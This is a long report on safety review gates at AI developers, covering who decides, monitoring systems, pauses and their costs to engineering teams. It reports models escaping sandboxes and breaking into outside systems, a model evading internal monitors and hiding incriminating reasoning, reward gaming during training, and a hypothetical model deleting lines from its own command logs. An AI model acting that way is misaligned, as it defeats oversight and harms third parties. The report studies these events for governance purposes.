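# Central safety review at AI developers and the cooperation of engineers and researchers

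## What a central safety review gate is and what it needs from staff

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, decide several times in a model's life whether it is safe enough for further training, use by the company's own staff or release to customers. A central safety team often contributes to these decisions by setting safety requirements, reviewing evidence or recommending a decision. It is separate from the development team, the engineers and researchers who train, test or ship the model. A review gate is a point where work on the model may not continue until a named person or group has examined it and agreed.

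Reviewers at a gate see mostly what the development team shows them, and that team has usually worked for months to pass the review. This is harder to address than the gate's formal powers, which are easy to write down.

### Where a gate can stand

A model is first pretrained, learning to predict the next piece of text across a large body of writing and code. A review gate for pretraining has to come before the run begins, when there is no finished model to test, so reviewers reason from smaller models and the training plan.

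Reinforcement learning follows. The model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure marks the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Models often run code and use tools at this stage, so they can do damage long before anyone discusses a release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. The company also kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. A gate can be placed partway through a run because training leaves saved copies of the model along the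 way.

Evaluation means testing what the model can do and how it behaves, and much of it happens during training. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company tracks signs of misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developers intended) from one training step to the next and uses them to help decide whether to continue or modify the run.

The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use the model before or without public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommends testing for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not give it, before anyone inside the company gets access. OpenAI describes a mandatory alignment evaluation before broader internal deployment of Astra, a model that the company thought might reach its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier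 Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a similar commitment from Google not to proceed with public release or large-scale internal use until a governance body has found the safety case adequate. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a specific activity is safe enough to proceed. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, stress that it must be structured and defensible, and that it argues for safety in a given context, so a case for internal use does not carry over to release. OpenAI treats safety cases for training as a goal to work towards, and concedes that safety cases for AI models may not be able to match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power.

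Release is the gate most people picture. It is also the latest one, and by then customers and launch plans hang on the answer.

Developers and researchers divide this sequence into different stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* has three: research, internal deployment and external deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) has two, with "deployment" covering any release to certain users or any application to real-world tasks. By that definition, a company has already deployed an unreleased model if its engineers write code with it, so a company that reviews only public launches leaves a large part of deployment unreviewed.

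### Who can say no

A blocking review can stop the work, while an advisory review can only make recommendations. These labels describe the reviewers' authority, so a gate can still block work when its reviewers are only advisory. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company said in August 2026 it would revise, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. The company also commits not to deploy a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, but leadership, not the advisory group, decides whether to hold a model back. Google's wording gives the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which reads like a blocking review, though the phrase alone does not specify who sits in that function or whether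 a chief executive could overrule it.

An override is a decision by senior management to proceed against a reviewer's recommendation, or to stop despite approval, for example by cancelling a launch that has passed every review. People usually have the first kind in mind.

Some central decisions apply to staff rather than to the model. A staffing control moves people to safety work or restricts who may work on a project. A development team can lose three engineers this way even if no reviewer has found fault with its model.

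### Why reviewers depend on the people they review

The development team knows what changed since the last version, which tests failed on Monday and passed on Wednesday, and whether someone fixed the model or the test in between. It has also heard the odd stories that users of an early version tell each other. A reviewer starts with a report, a form and whatever access the team has set up.

Standard tests narrow this gap but don't close it. OpenAI builds its fixed tests largely from failures it has already identified, and it worries that models sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a kind of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. The company was trying out, in limited internal use, a model that could work alone for very long periods. During one internal evaluation,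 the instructions told the model to post its results only to Slack. The model spent about an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to keep it off the open internet, and published the results on a public code-sharing site. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, added monitoring and then restored limited use. This is the company's own account, and it supports the company's existing preference for learning from gradual deployment, but an admission that its tests missed something is more believable than a claim that they caught everything.

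Outside reviewers depend even more on staff cooperation. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four research organisations would work inside the company as "embedded assessors". The company promised discussions with the engineers and researchers responsible for the work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack. Employees matter, she said, because they "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to further staff. A central safety team inside the company will usually have better access, but its reviewers still have to know which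 Slack channels to read.

### What cooperation consists of

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model called Heron on Thursday, and the central safety team approved it on Monday. On Tuesday afternoon Ines, an engineer on the development team, reads 200 test runs in which Heron fixes bugs in a piece of software. The fixes work, but in three of the runs the model also deleted lines from the log that records its own commands. The release form has fields for hacking skill, biological knowledge and refusal of harmful requests, but none for tampering with logs. Ines has to decide whether to tell the reviewers.

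Ines has respectable reasons to wait. Only three of 200 runs (1.5%) were odd, the test software may have a bug, and the model may have been tidying up a full log. But suppose she runs the test another 50 times and sees nothing odd. If the true rate is 1.5%, there is still about a 47% chance (0.985^50) that all 50 runs would be clean. She would need about 200 clean runs to bring that chance just under 5%. If she told the reviewers on Wednesday only that "we reran it and it did not recur", the note would be true but almost worthless, and they could not tell without the numbers.

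Cooperation, in this report's sense, is a set of acts that an observer could in principle check:

- The team submits early, while the reviewers can still do something with the material. For Ines that means Tuesday, with the possible bug marked as a possible bug, and not Friday with a full explanation.
- It volunteers bad results, including those for which the form has no field.
- It gives reviewers working access: the raw logs, the test software, a copy of Heron to run themselves and an engineer who answers questions. A summary slide is not working access.
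- It fixes what the reviewers find. Training Heron to pass this one log test, while it still hides its tracks elsewhere, does not count.
- It keeps to the purpose of a rule. If any retrained model needs a fresh review, a team that retrains Heron on Wednesday and files the change as a "configuration update" has found a wording that fits and defeated the point.

Compliance is less than this, because it means only doing what the rule demands. Ines complies fully even if she says nothing, since every field on the form is correct. The difference is familiar outside the frontier laboratories too. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of practitioners who work on or around responsible AI, the effort inside technology companies to find harms such as unfairness, misuse or privacy loss in AI products. Many of those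 practitioners feared that their own processes were turning into "check-the-box" exercises, and they mostly blamed a shortage of time, money and staff. This makes it harder for an outsider to interpret a thin document, since the team that wrote it may have been exhausted rather than withholding information.

Cooperation is also different from agreement. Ines may think the log deletions are harmless and the launch should go ahead, but she can still send the three runs to the reviewers with that argument. A colleague who cares a great deal about AI risk might withhold the result because he is sure it is a bug. Asking staff whether they support safety work therefore reveals little about whether they cooperate with it. Deng and colleagues found that awareness of responsible AI has risen clearly since 2019, but that practitioners who endorse its values do not always prioritize them in daily work.

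### Two ways trust fails

What Ines does on Tuesday depends partly on what she expects to happen on Wednesday.

Suppose she reports, and within the hour the reviewers delay the launch by two weeks without asking her about the suspected bug or giving her a reason. They may well have made the right call. But she has learned that reporting a problem brings an order, and next time she will probably want her 200 clean runs before she writes to anyone. Researchers study this feeling of being controlled without being heard in work on voice, the chance to give the decision-maker one's view, and procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how a decision was made, as distinct from its result.

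Suppose the reviewer takes her report seriously, works through the night and recommends a delay. Senior managers listen, thank him and launch on Thursday. As far as he can see, his recommendation changed nothing. Safety staff who go through this often enough may stop pressing, or leave. It also harms the development team, because Ines has annoyed her colleagues for a report that had no effect. Deng and colleagues found conditions that could lead to this in ordinary technology companies. Leaders frequently push back on people who advocate responsible AI work when it would cost money or delay a launch, and limited resources and weak support discourage others from doing the work.

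A single override proves little, since the three runs might have reflected a bug and the managers might have had good reasons. Gates are hard to design because the obvious fixes conflict. An easier appeals process makes builders feel heard, but safety staff may see it as another way to be overruled.

### What kinds of evidence exist

There is little direct measurement of any of this inside the leading AI laboratories. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that internal deployments face limited external oversight and lists governance among what developers should disclose.

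The laboratories' own documents are good evidence of who formally decides and what the company has promised. Sometimes, as with the model that escaped its sandbox, they also record what happened. They rarely show whether engineers submit early or hold things back, and results that nobody reported don't appear in them. Outside gradings of these documents have the same limitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives Google's framework 12% for culture based on its text, so the score reflects what Google wrote down, and the culture itself could be better or worse.

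Embedded assessors get closer, but with limits on what they can publish. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of Apollo Research, one of the four organisations at OpenAI. Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. Engineers' private views of the review process are hard to establish independently, so they are the kind of finding most likely to go unpublished.

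Press accounts and court filings describe episodes that companies would not have chosen to publish. However, they often come from people who lost an argument or are trying to win a case, and they cannot show how common such episodes are. ITPro reported that California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, but this is one party's claim until a court tests it.

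Interviews and surveys in technology companies make up the largest body of systematic research. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues collected, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and 28 used surveys. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work, and two ran controlled experiments. The literature therefore contains much about how practitioners explain their work, but little about what they do and even less about what causes it. Someone who hid a test result is also unlikely to tell an interviewer about it.

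Research in other professions, such as medicine and aviation, can partly fill that gap, because researchers there have been able to run experiments and count incidents. This research can show that a mechanism operates among skilled people working under time pressure, but not how strong it is at a company where the hazard is a new kind of model and the people who understand the model best are also the ones waiting to launch it.

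## How the review gates at AI developers work

Outsiders can read only the formal rules of a review gate. In 2023, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy, a set of rules for keeping the risks of a company's most capable models at an acceptable level. Twelve developers now have one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

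OpenAI's rules give someone a role at nearly every step from the first test to the board. But OpenAI wrote them mainly for release, and in the summer of 2026 several developers' models caused damage well before they were released.

### From the first test to the board

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each kind of capability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly widens an existing route to severe harm, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it opens a route with no real precedent. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before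 it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

The rules apply to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. They also apply to AI agents (models that act on their own with tools) that are a substantial advance, even if only staff will use them, and to significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model. They cover a minor update only if the model's capabilities jump unexpectedly. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. So if a team retrains Heron, the model in the earlier example, and files the change as a "configuration update", the group can reject that label, but only if someone tells it that the label is in doubt.

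**Testing.** OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and decides in advance which scores suggest that a threshold may be near. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because a determined attacker would try to get around the refusals. It treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The advisory group can also ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks on the model by human experts, laboratory studies or outside evaluations.

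Astra shows why automated scores are not enough. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers in training and the score might reflect memory rather than skill. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by experts, it then broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

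The test results go to the advisory group in a Capabilities Report, together with "any noteworthy observations that should affect interpretation of the results". Ines, the engineer who saw Heron delete lines from its own log, could include her three odd runs there, although the wording seems to be about quirks of the tests more than quirks of the model. OpenAI does not name the team that writes the report, which is a significant omission because that team decides what is noteworthy. The group then either determines whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for more evidence.

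**The Safeguards Report.** If a threshold applies, another report lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, the remaining risk and any known limitations. It must cover both malicious users and a misaligned model acting on its own. Heron's log deletions could matter a great deal here, because if Heron had High hacking ability and a tendency to undermine its safeguards, OpenAI would have to show that the safeguards hold up anyway. If Heron were below High in all three areas, the framework would not require this, and Ines's finding would depend on whatever other reviews the company runs.

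OpenAI's advisory group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI says the group will try to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The group also considers what other companies have already released. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it publicly acknowledges the change, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

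The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the advisory group's members and chair, and can decide without the group's participation. OpenAI states explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster". This is sensible because a reviewer could otherwise block a launch by never finishing the review, but it also means that an unfinished review cannot by itself stop a launch.

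The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Only the board can overrule the chief executive. However, the framework does not automatically send rejected recommendations to the board, so the committee has to notice the disagreement or ask about it.

Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material. Any employee can also report a suspected violation or a concern about how the company applies the framework. A development team that thinks a safeguard is excessive has no appeal procedure. It can argue its case to leadership, which makes the decision anyway, but the outcome may then depend on who has influence with the chief executive.

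OpenAI also has a newer document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which responds to Californian and European law. It sets a much lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. In it, OpenAI undertakes to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that judgment might no longer hold. Recording those conditions is useful because reviewers know in advance what should lead them to reconsider. But the framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has released, and applies to internal use only in some cases.

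### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in the company's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their own models had broken into other organisations during tests.

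A release gate relies on evidence from testing, so it comes too late to make the testing itself safe. OpenAI's immediate response was to pause its frontier models in research systems wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the paused workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. More lasting controls followed within weeks.

### Gates inside development

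OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra lists "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". As written, this is stronger than the release procedure, in which the advisory group can only recommend. But the overview doesn't specify a pass mark, who judges the result, or whether a senior manager could approve the model even if it failed.

Far more is public about monitoring. Before the summer, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, and did not monitor some other uses of tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

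The system works in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the fragment of text a model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and tool actions and look for things like data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after suspicious activity surfaces. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

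This 30-minute pause rule reverses the usual burden of proof. Under the release procedure, somebody has to persuade leadership to hold a model back. Under this rule, the activity stops unless somebody can clear it, so "we're still looking into it" is a reason to pause. The rule also gives the research team a strong incentive to cooperate, because its knowledge of the run may be the quickest way to show that an alert is false. But that incentive could also lead the teams to dismiss a real alert, especially late at night, when an expensive run is at stake and a researcher on the call is sure it's a bug. How well the rule works depends a lot on how strictly the teams read "conclusively".

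Some evidence suggests that the alerts come fast enough. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through the new system, and Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. That was more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Even if the paged teams had used their full half hour, they would have had more than a day left. But OpenAI built the system after the incident and knew what to look for, so this was a fairly easy test.

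On 20 September, a model that OpenAI was training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and reached the live internet. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

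The same report describes a central "Control Room" that can cut off further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of a stop order. OpenAI built it into the systems that run the models, so research projects do not each need their own off switch. This makes a gate less dependent on the development team's goodwill, although someone still has to give the order.

This process, including the 30-minute rule, starts only if a monitor raises an alert. In tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, and OpenAI found it less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. Overall, though, OpenAI found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor.

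### The Critical rule in practice

Astra also tested the Preparedness Framework's strictest rule, a guideline to halt further development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The published framework contained no such standard. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's governance document describes treating a model as over a threshold in that situation.

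OpenAI tightened its security requirements and paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. On 1 September it formally designated Astra as Critical and, in the same announcement, judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later.

It is unclear whether the tightened requirements were the missing standard, written in a hurry by people who had been thinking about it for a while, or whether OpenAI softened its strictest rule the first time it applied. The company did accept real delays, which makes the second explanation less convincing. But it wrote its announcements in terms of what "we" concluded, so an outsider cannot tell whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended this course or who found the new controls good enough for work to continue. When the rule requires a halt and the company does something else, it should probably explain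 why publicly.

### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's September proposal on safety cases for frontier reinforcement learning went further than the August rules. The most detailed account of the proposed procedure is 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. According to the article, OpenAI is still putting the guidelines into practice internally.

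The safety case has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Someone other than its author then looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent report. The training team has to respond to this report before the case goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.

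Giving each leader a veto makes a gate much stricter than a majority vote would. Suppose three leaders review a run that should not go ahead, and each has a 30% chance of missing the problem. If their judgments were independent, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3^3). If the run were fine and each had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, at least one would stop it about 27% of the time (1 − 0.9^3). In practice the protection is weaker, because the three read the same safety case and dissent report and are likely to miss the same things. There may also be fewer false alarms, since a senior leader will think hard before being the only one to stop a major run.

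The guidelines also cover less dramatic failures. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the related training pauses automatically, whereas the August rule required people to pause it. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security hole, the company must have a plan ready to pause all affected runs. The senior leader in charge of a run is responsible for its safety case, and OpenAI ties that responsibility to performance reviews. The board's committee gets access to the documents, and auditors get enough access to verify the claims in them.

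It is unclear how these vetoes fit with the Preparedness Framework, which gives all final decisions to the chief executive or a designate. If the head of safety vetoes a run and the chief executive wants it to continue, the two sets of rules seem to conflict, and I expect that case to matter most. OpenAI's account of 18 November does not resolve the conflict. A model now needs one safety review to move from research to internal deployment and another before external deployment, but OpenAI writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. This could be loose drafting, or it could mean that many of these reviews never reach the group.

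### Anthropic's waiting period

Anthropic's standing rules are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, now in its third version. OpenAI has acknowledged that its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports parallel an earlier version of that policy.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company will wait 14 days before it uses any new advanced model to help build that model's successors, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. Amodei had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. He said Anthropic may lengthen the period over time, and that even a short wait keeps a new model from starting on the next generation immediately.

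This two-week wait is not strictly a review gate, because the model becomes available for the work on day 15 whether or not the reviewers have examined it. The advantage of a fixed wait is that a team cannot shorten it by writing a more persuasive report, and reviewers don't have to justify every day of it to impatient colleagues.

Whether 14 days is long depends on how often new models arrive. If a developer finished one every 120 days, a 14-day wait would take up about 12% of the cycle, and Amodei's 60 to 90 days would take up 50% to 75%. The rule's effect also depends on what counts as using a new model to build its successor, such as whether an engineer could ask it on day three to fix a bug in some training code. A strict definition would inconvenience many people, but the rule would have little effect if the definition were loose.

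Anthropic also put off pretraining its next model from November to at least January, a rare public example of a stop before pretraining. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. The company had also recently postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. The press accounts present these as decisions by the company and its chief executive and mention no recommendation from a safety team, so they reveal little about who inside Anthropic has the authority to stop such work.

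### Proposals for shared thresholds

On the same day as Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits for the whole industry. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. The first threshold would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour. To compare models, Altman and Brockman suggested a set of tests that would include perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts what comes next in a text. Perplexity is presumably attractive partly because developers can measure it early in training, before a model is capable enough to be worth testing for hacking.

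Amodei wants something similar, but enforced from outside the company. He called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for blocking the training or deployment of models whose capabilities pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a gate would change the position of a company's own safety team, because managers could no longer settle every disagreement in-house. Both were proposals as of the end of November.

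### The gates compared

The Google row below is based on the commitment quoted earlier. "Not stated" means the document or press account used for the row does not address the point. The company may still have a rule about it, published elsewhere or kept internal.

| Gate | Trigger | Evidence | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can override | How a development team can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
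| OpenAI: release | A deployment could plausibly reach a capability threshold that existing safeguards do not cover | Capabilities Report; Safeguards Report if a threshold is in play | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designate | The board | No appeal procedure; staff can report concerns about how OpenAI applies the framework |
| OpenAI: internal use of Astra | Planned use by staff | Alignment evaluation | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
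| OpenAI: monitoring alert | Likely violation of a critical security boundary | The model's internal activity, reasoning and tool actions | Automated monitors raise the alert | The paged safety, security and research teams | Not stated | Show within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
| OpenAI: frontier reinforcement learning, as described by 卜 | Start or continuation of a run | Safety case and dissent report | The dissent report gives an independent view of the risk | Senior leaders, each with a veto | Not stated | Answer the dissent report before the leaders review the case |
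| Anthropic: using a new model to build its successors, as described by Global News | A new advanced model | None; 14 days must pass | Not stated | Anthropic sets the length of the wait | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic: next pretraining run, as described by WPXI | Planned start of the run | Progress on safety and security | Not stated | Anthropic; individual reviewers not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
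| Google: release or large-scale internal use | Planned release or large-scale internal use | Safety case | Not stated | "The appropriate governance function" | Not stated | Not stated |

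## What review and reassignment cost a development team

A review gate takes time from a development team even when the team passes. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work that was already under way and publicly described the consequences. Both companies gave management's view, so more is known about the delays than about what the engineers thought of them.

### The pauses of 2026

In August, OpenAI paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns for the first time, according to Fortune (2026). The pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks, but some researchers waited longer. OpenAI reviewed its paused workloads (individual training, testing or research jobs) one by one, and some resumed under new controls while others needed changes first. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. The largest planned training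 run restarted on 28 August, but OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

How long a researcher waited therefore depended on which workload she was running. OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads to the new systems first, which is sensible but delays everyone else. Suppose 50 workloads are waiting and engineers can move 10 a week. If 10 are safety workloads and go first, they wait about half a week on average, while the other 40 wait about three weeks on average and as long as five.

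OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure for the money or working hours lost. It also presented the pause as evidence that it was pacing its development, so it had some reason to stress how much it had given up.

OpenAI says monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. Inference means running a model rather than changing it through training, though reinforcement learning also needs a lot of it. If a team uses 100 units of compute to run a model, monitoring uses about 20 more. A team with a fixed allowance for both can therefore do about 17% less work (100/120 is 83%). Unlike the pause, this overhead lasts as long as the monitoring does. OpenAI notes that it varies substantially between workloads, and does not say whether it comes out of each team's own allowance.

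Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes disruptions at the company that began earlier in the year. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model because the model had begun to game its scoring. In April it froze all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments for about a month. An environment is a task together with the procedure that scores the model's attempts. The environments' owners spent the freeze testing and repairing them, and every repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could be used in another training run. After the summer's incidents Anthropic also paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for a manual review at the end of August.

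During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems that ranged from broken tasks to scoring that a model could cheat. Training on faulty environments can also waste a team's time, as it did for three days in February. So some of the time that seems lost to a review goes to repairs the team would have had to make later anyway, perhaps at a worse moment.

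At the end of November, Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News. He also wrote that setbacks in launching models, both internally and commercially, had led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News. Investors did not seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's price is weak evidence about a company that had been on the stock market for 11 days. But a delay can be painful for the people whose project stops even if it does the company no obvious harm.

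The predictability of a pause matters as well as its length. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. His concern was public safety, but predictability also helps development teams. Without notice of a pause, a team can't plan other work around it and is left with half-finished experiments and people with nothing to run.

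### Why queues get long so quickly

In most reviews, a team submits its evidence and waits its turn, with no company-wide pause. Waits grow long well before the reviewers reach full capacity, and the simplest mathematical model of a queue shows why.

Suppose requests arrive at random, at an average rate of A a week. Reviewers handle them one at a time in order of arrival, and could clear C a week on average if they always had work. Review times vary at random too, in such a way that the time already spent on a case gives no clue to how much longer it will take. Nobody withdraws a request, and C is larger than A. The mean time from submission to decision, W, is then:

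W = 1/(C − A)

To derive this, suppose a new request has L others ahead of it on average. Each request, including the new one, takes an average of 1/C of a week, so W = (L + 1)/C. In the long run, L also equals A × W, because A new requests arrive every week and each stays for W weeks on average. Replacing L with A × W and rearranging gives the formula.

With C = 10, the review itself takes a tenth of a week on average, or half a working day. The mean time to a decision is half a week at A = 8 and two weeks at A = 9.5. This 19% rise in requests quadruples the mean time to a decision and raises the average number of requests waiting or under review from four to 19. In this model, about 14% of requests take more than twice the mean time, which is over four weeks at A = 9.5. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any AI developer.

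Even the shorter queue would be too slow for Ines, the engineer who found on Tuesday that Heron had deleted lines from its own log. If she reports it that afternoon and the decision takes the average half a week, she hears on Friday, a day after the planned launch. With the longer queue, she might be tempted to submit a half-finished report to hold a place. If many teams do this, reviewers have to send back more incomplete cases, and the queue gets even longer.

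Real reviews break several of the model's assumptions. Requests bunch up before launch dates, which lengthens the waits, and reviewers can take urgent cases out of order. The formula also treats C as fixed, but reviewers with a large backlog may clear more cases by looking less closely at each one.

If A is larger than C, the formula no longer applies and the backlog keeps growing. With 12 requests a week and capacity for 10, it grows by about two a week. Anthropic was in roughly this position in spring 2026. It was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to judge each one that the automated checks flagged. Bad environments began arriving faster than the company could filter or fix them. The April freeze stopped new arrivals while the company rebuilt the review process.

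Anthropic also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training too long. The company does not attribute these mistakes to overload, though that would be an obvious explanation.

### The compliance budget

Besides waiting at a gate, an engineer has to fill in forms, rerun tests, move her code to a more secure system and answer questions about all of it. *The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) proposes that people will put a limited amount of effort into security before they stop complying. The paper draws on interviews with 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. Their decisions depended mainly on the burdens and benefits that compliance brought them, or that they expected it to bring, and on those they thought it brought the company.

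Each person has one budget for all such demands. Sasse explains in *Designing for the Human Element in Security* that the perceived burden adds up across tasks and matters more than the measurable one. Her examples include spending 30 minutes a day logging in and two hours a month updating passwords. Someone with that burden may ignore the next rule even if it takes five minutes and makes perfect sense.

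A central safety team can see its own form but not everything else that reached the same engineer that week. Suppose the form takes Ines 20 minutes, which the safety team may reasonably consider very little to ask. If she has just spent three days moving her tests to a new sandbox for the security team, the form could still be what makes her stop volunteering information.

Seventeen interviews can suggest how people reason, but they cannot establish how large the budget is or when it runs out. The interviewees were also explaining their own behaviour, which people do imperfectly. The idea is based on tasks such as using passwords, encrypting data and updating software. These are simpler than a review of an AI model, where an engineer has to judge what is worth reporting.

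Later research supports the general idea. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed 118 interviews at a multinational company, and 108 of the participants said they took active steps to protect sensitive information. Some still broke rules that they found too slow or impossible to follow, so a lack of goodwill was not the main problem. Nineteen said they behaved securely because it took little effort or came with something they were already doing. One described a new wing with shared desks, where nobody could leave papers out. However, the participants had answered an invitation in a company newsletter, so they may have cared more about security than their colleagues.

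In a more recent survey of nearly 300 full-time American employees, Goel, Malik and Sinha found that people were most likely to be exhausted by security rules that interfered with their main work. Parker's *'Security Fatigue' May Weaken Digital Defenses* (2026), the University at Albany's account of the study, adds that employees who disengaged had often complied before. People who understood the risks were more likely to keep complying even when tired.

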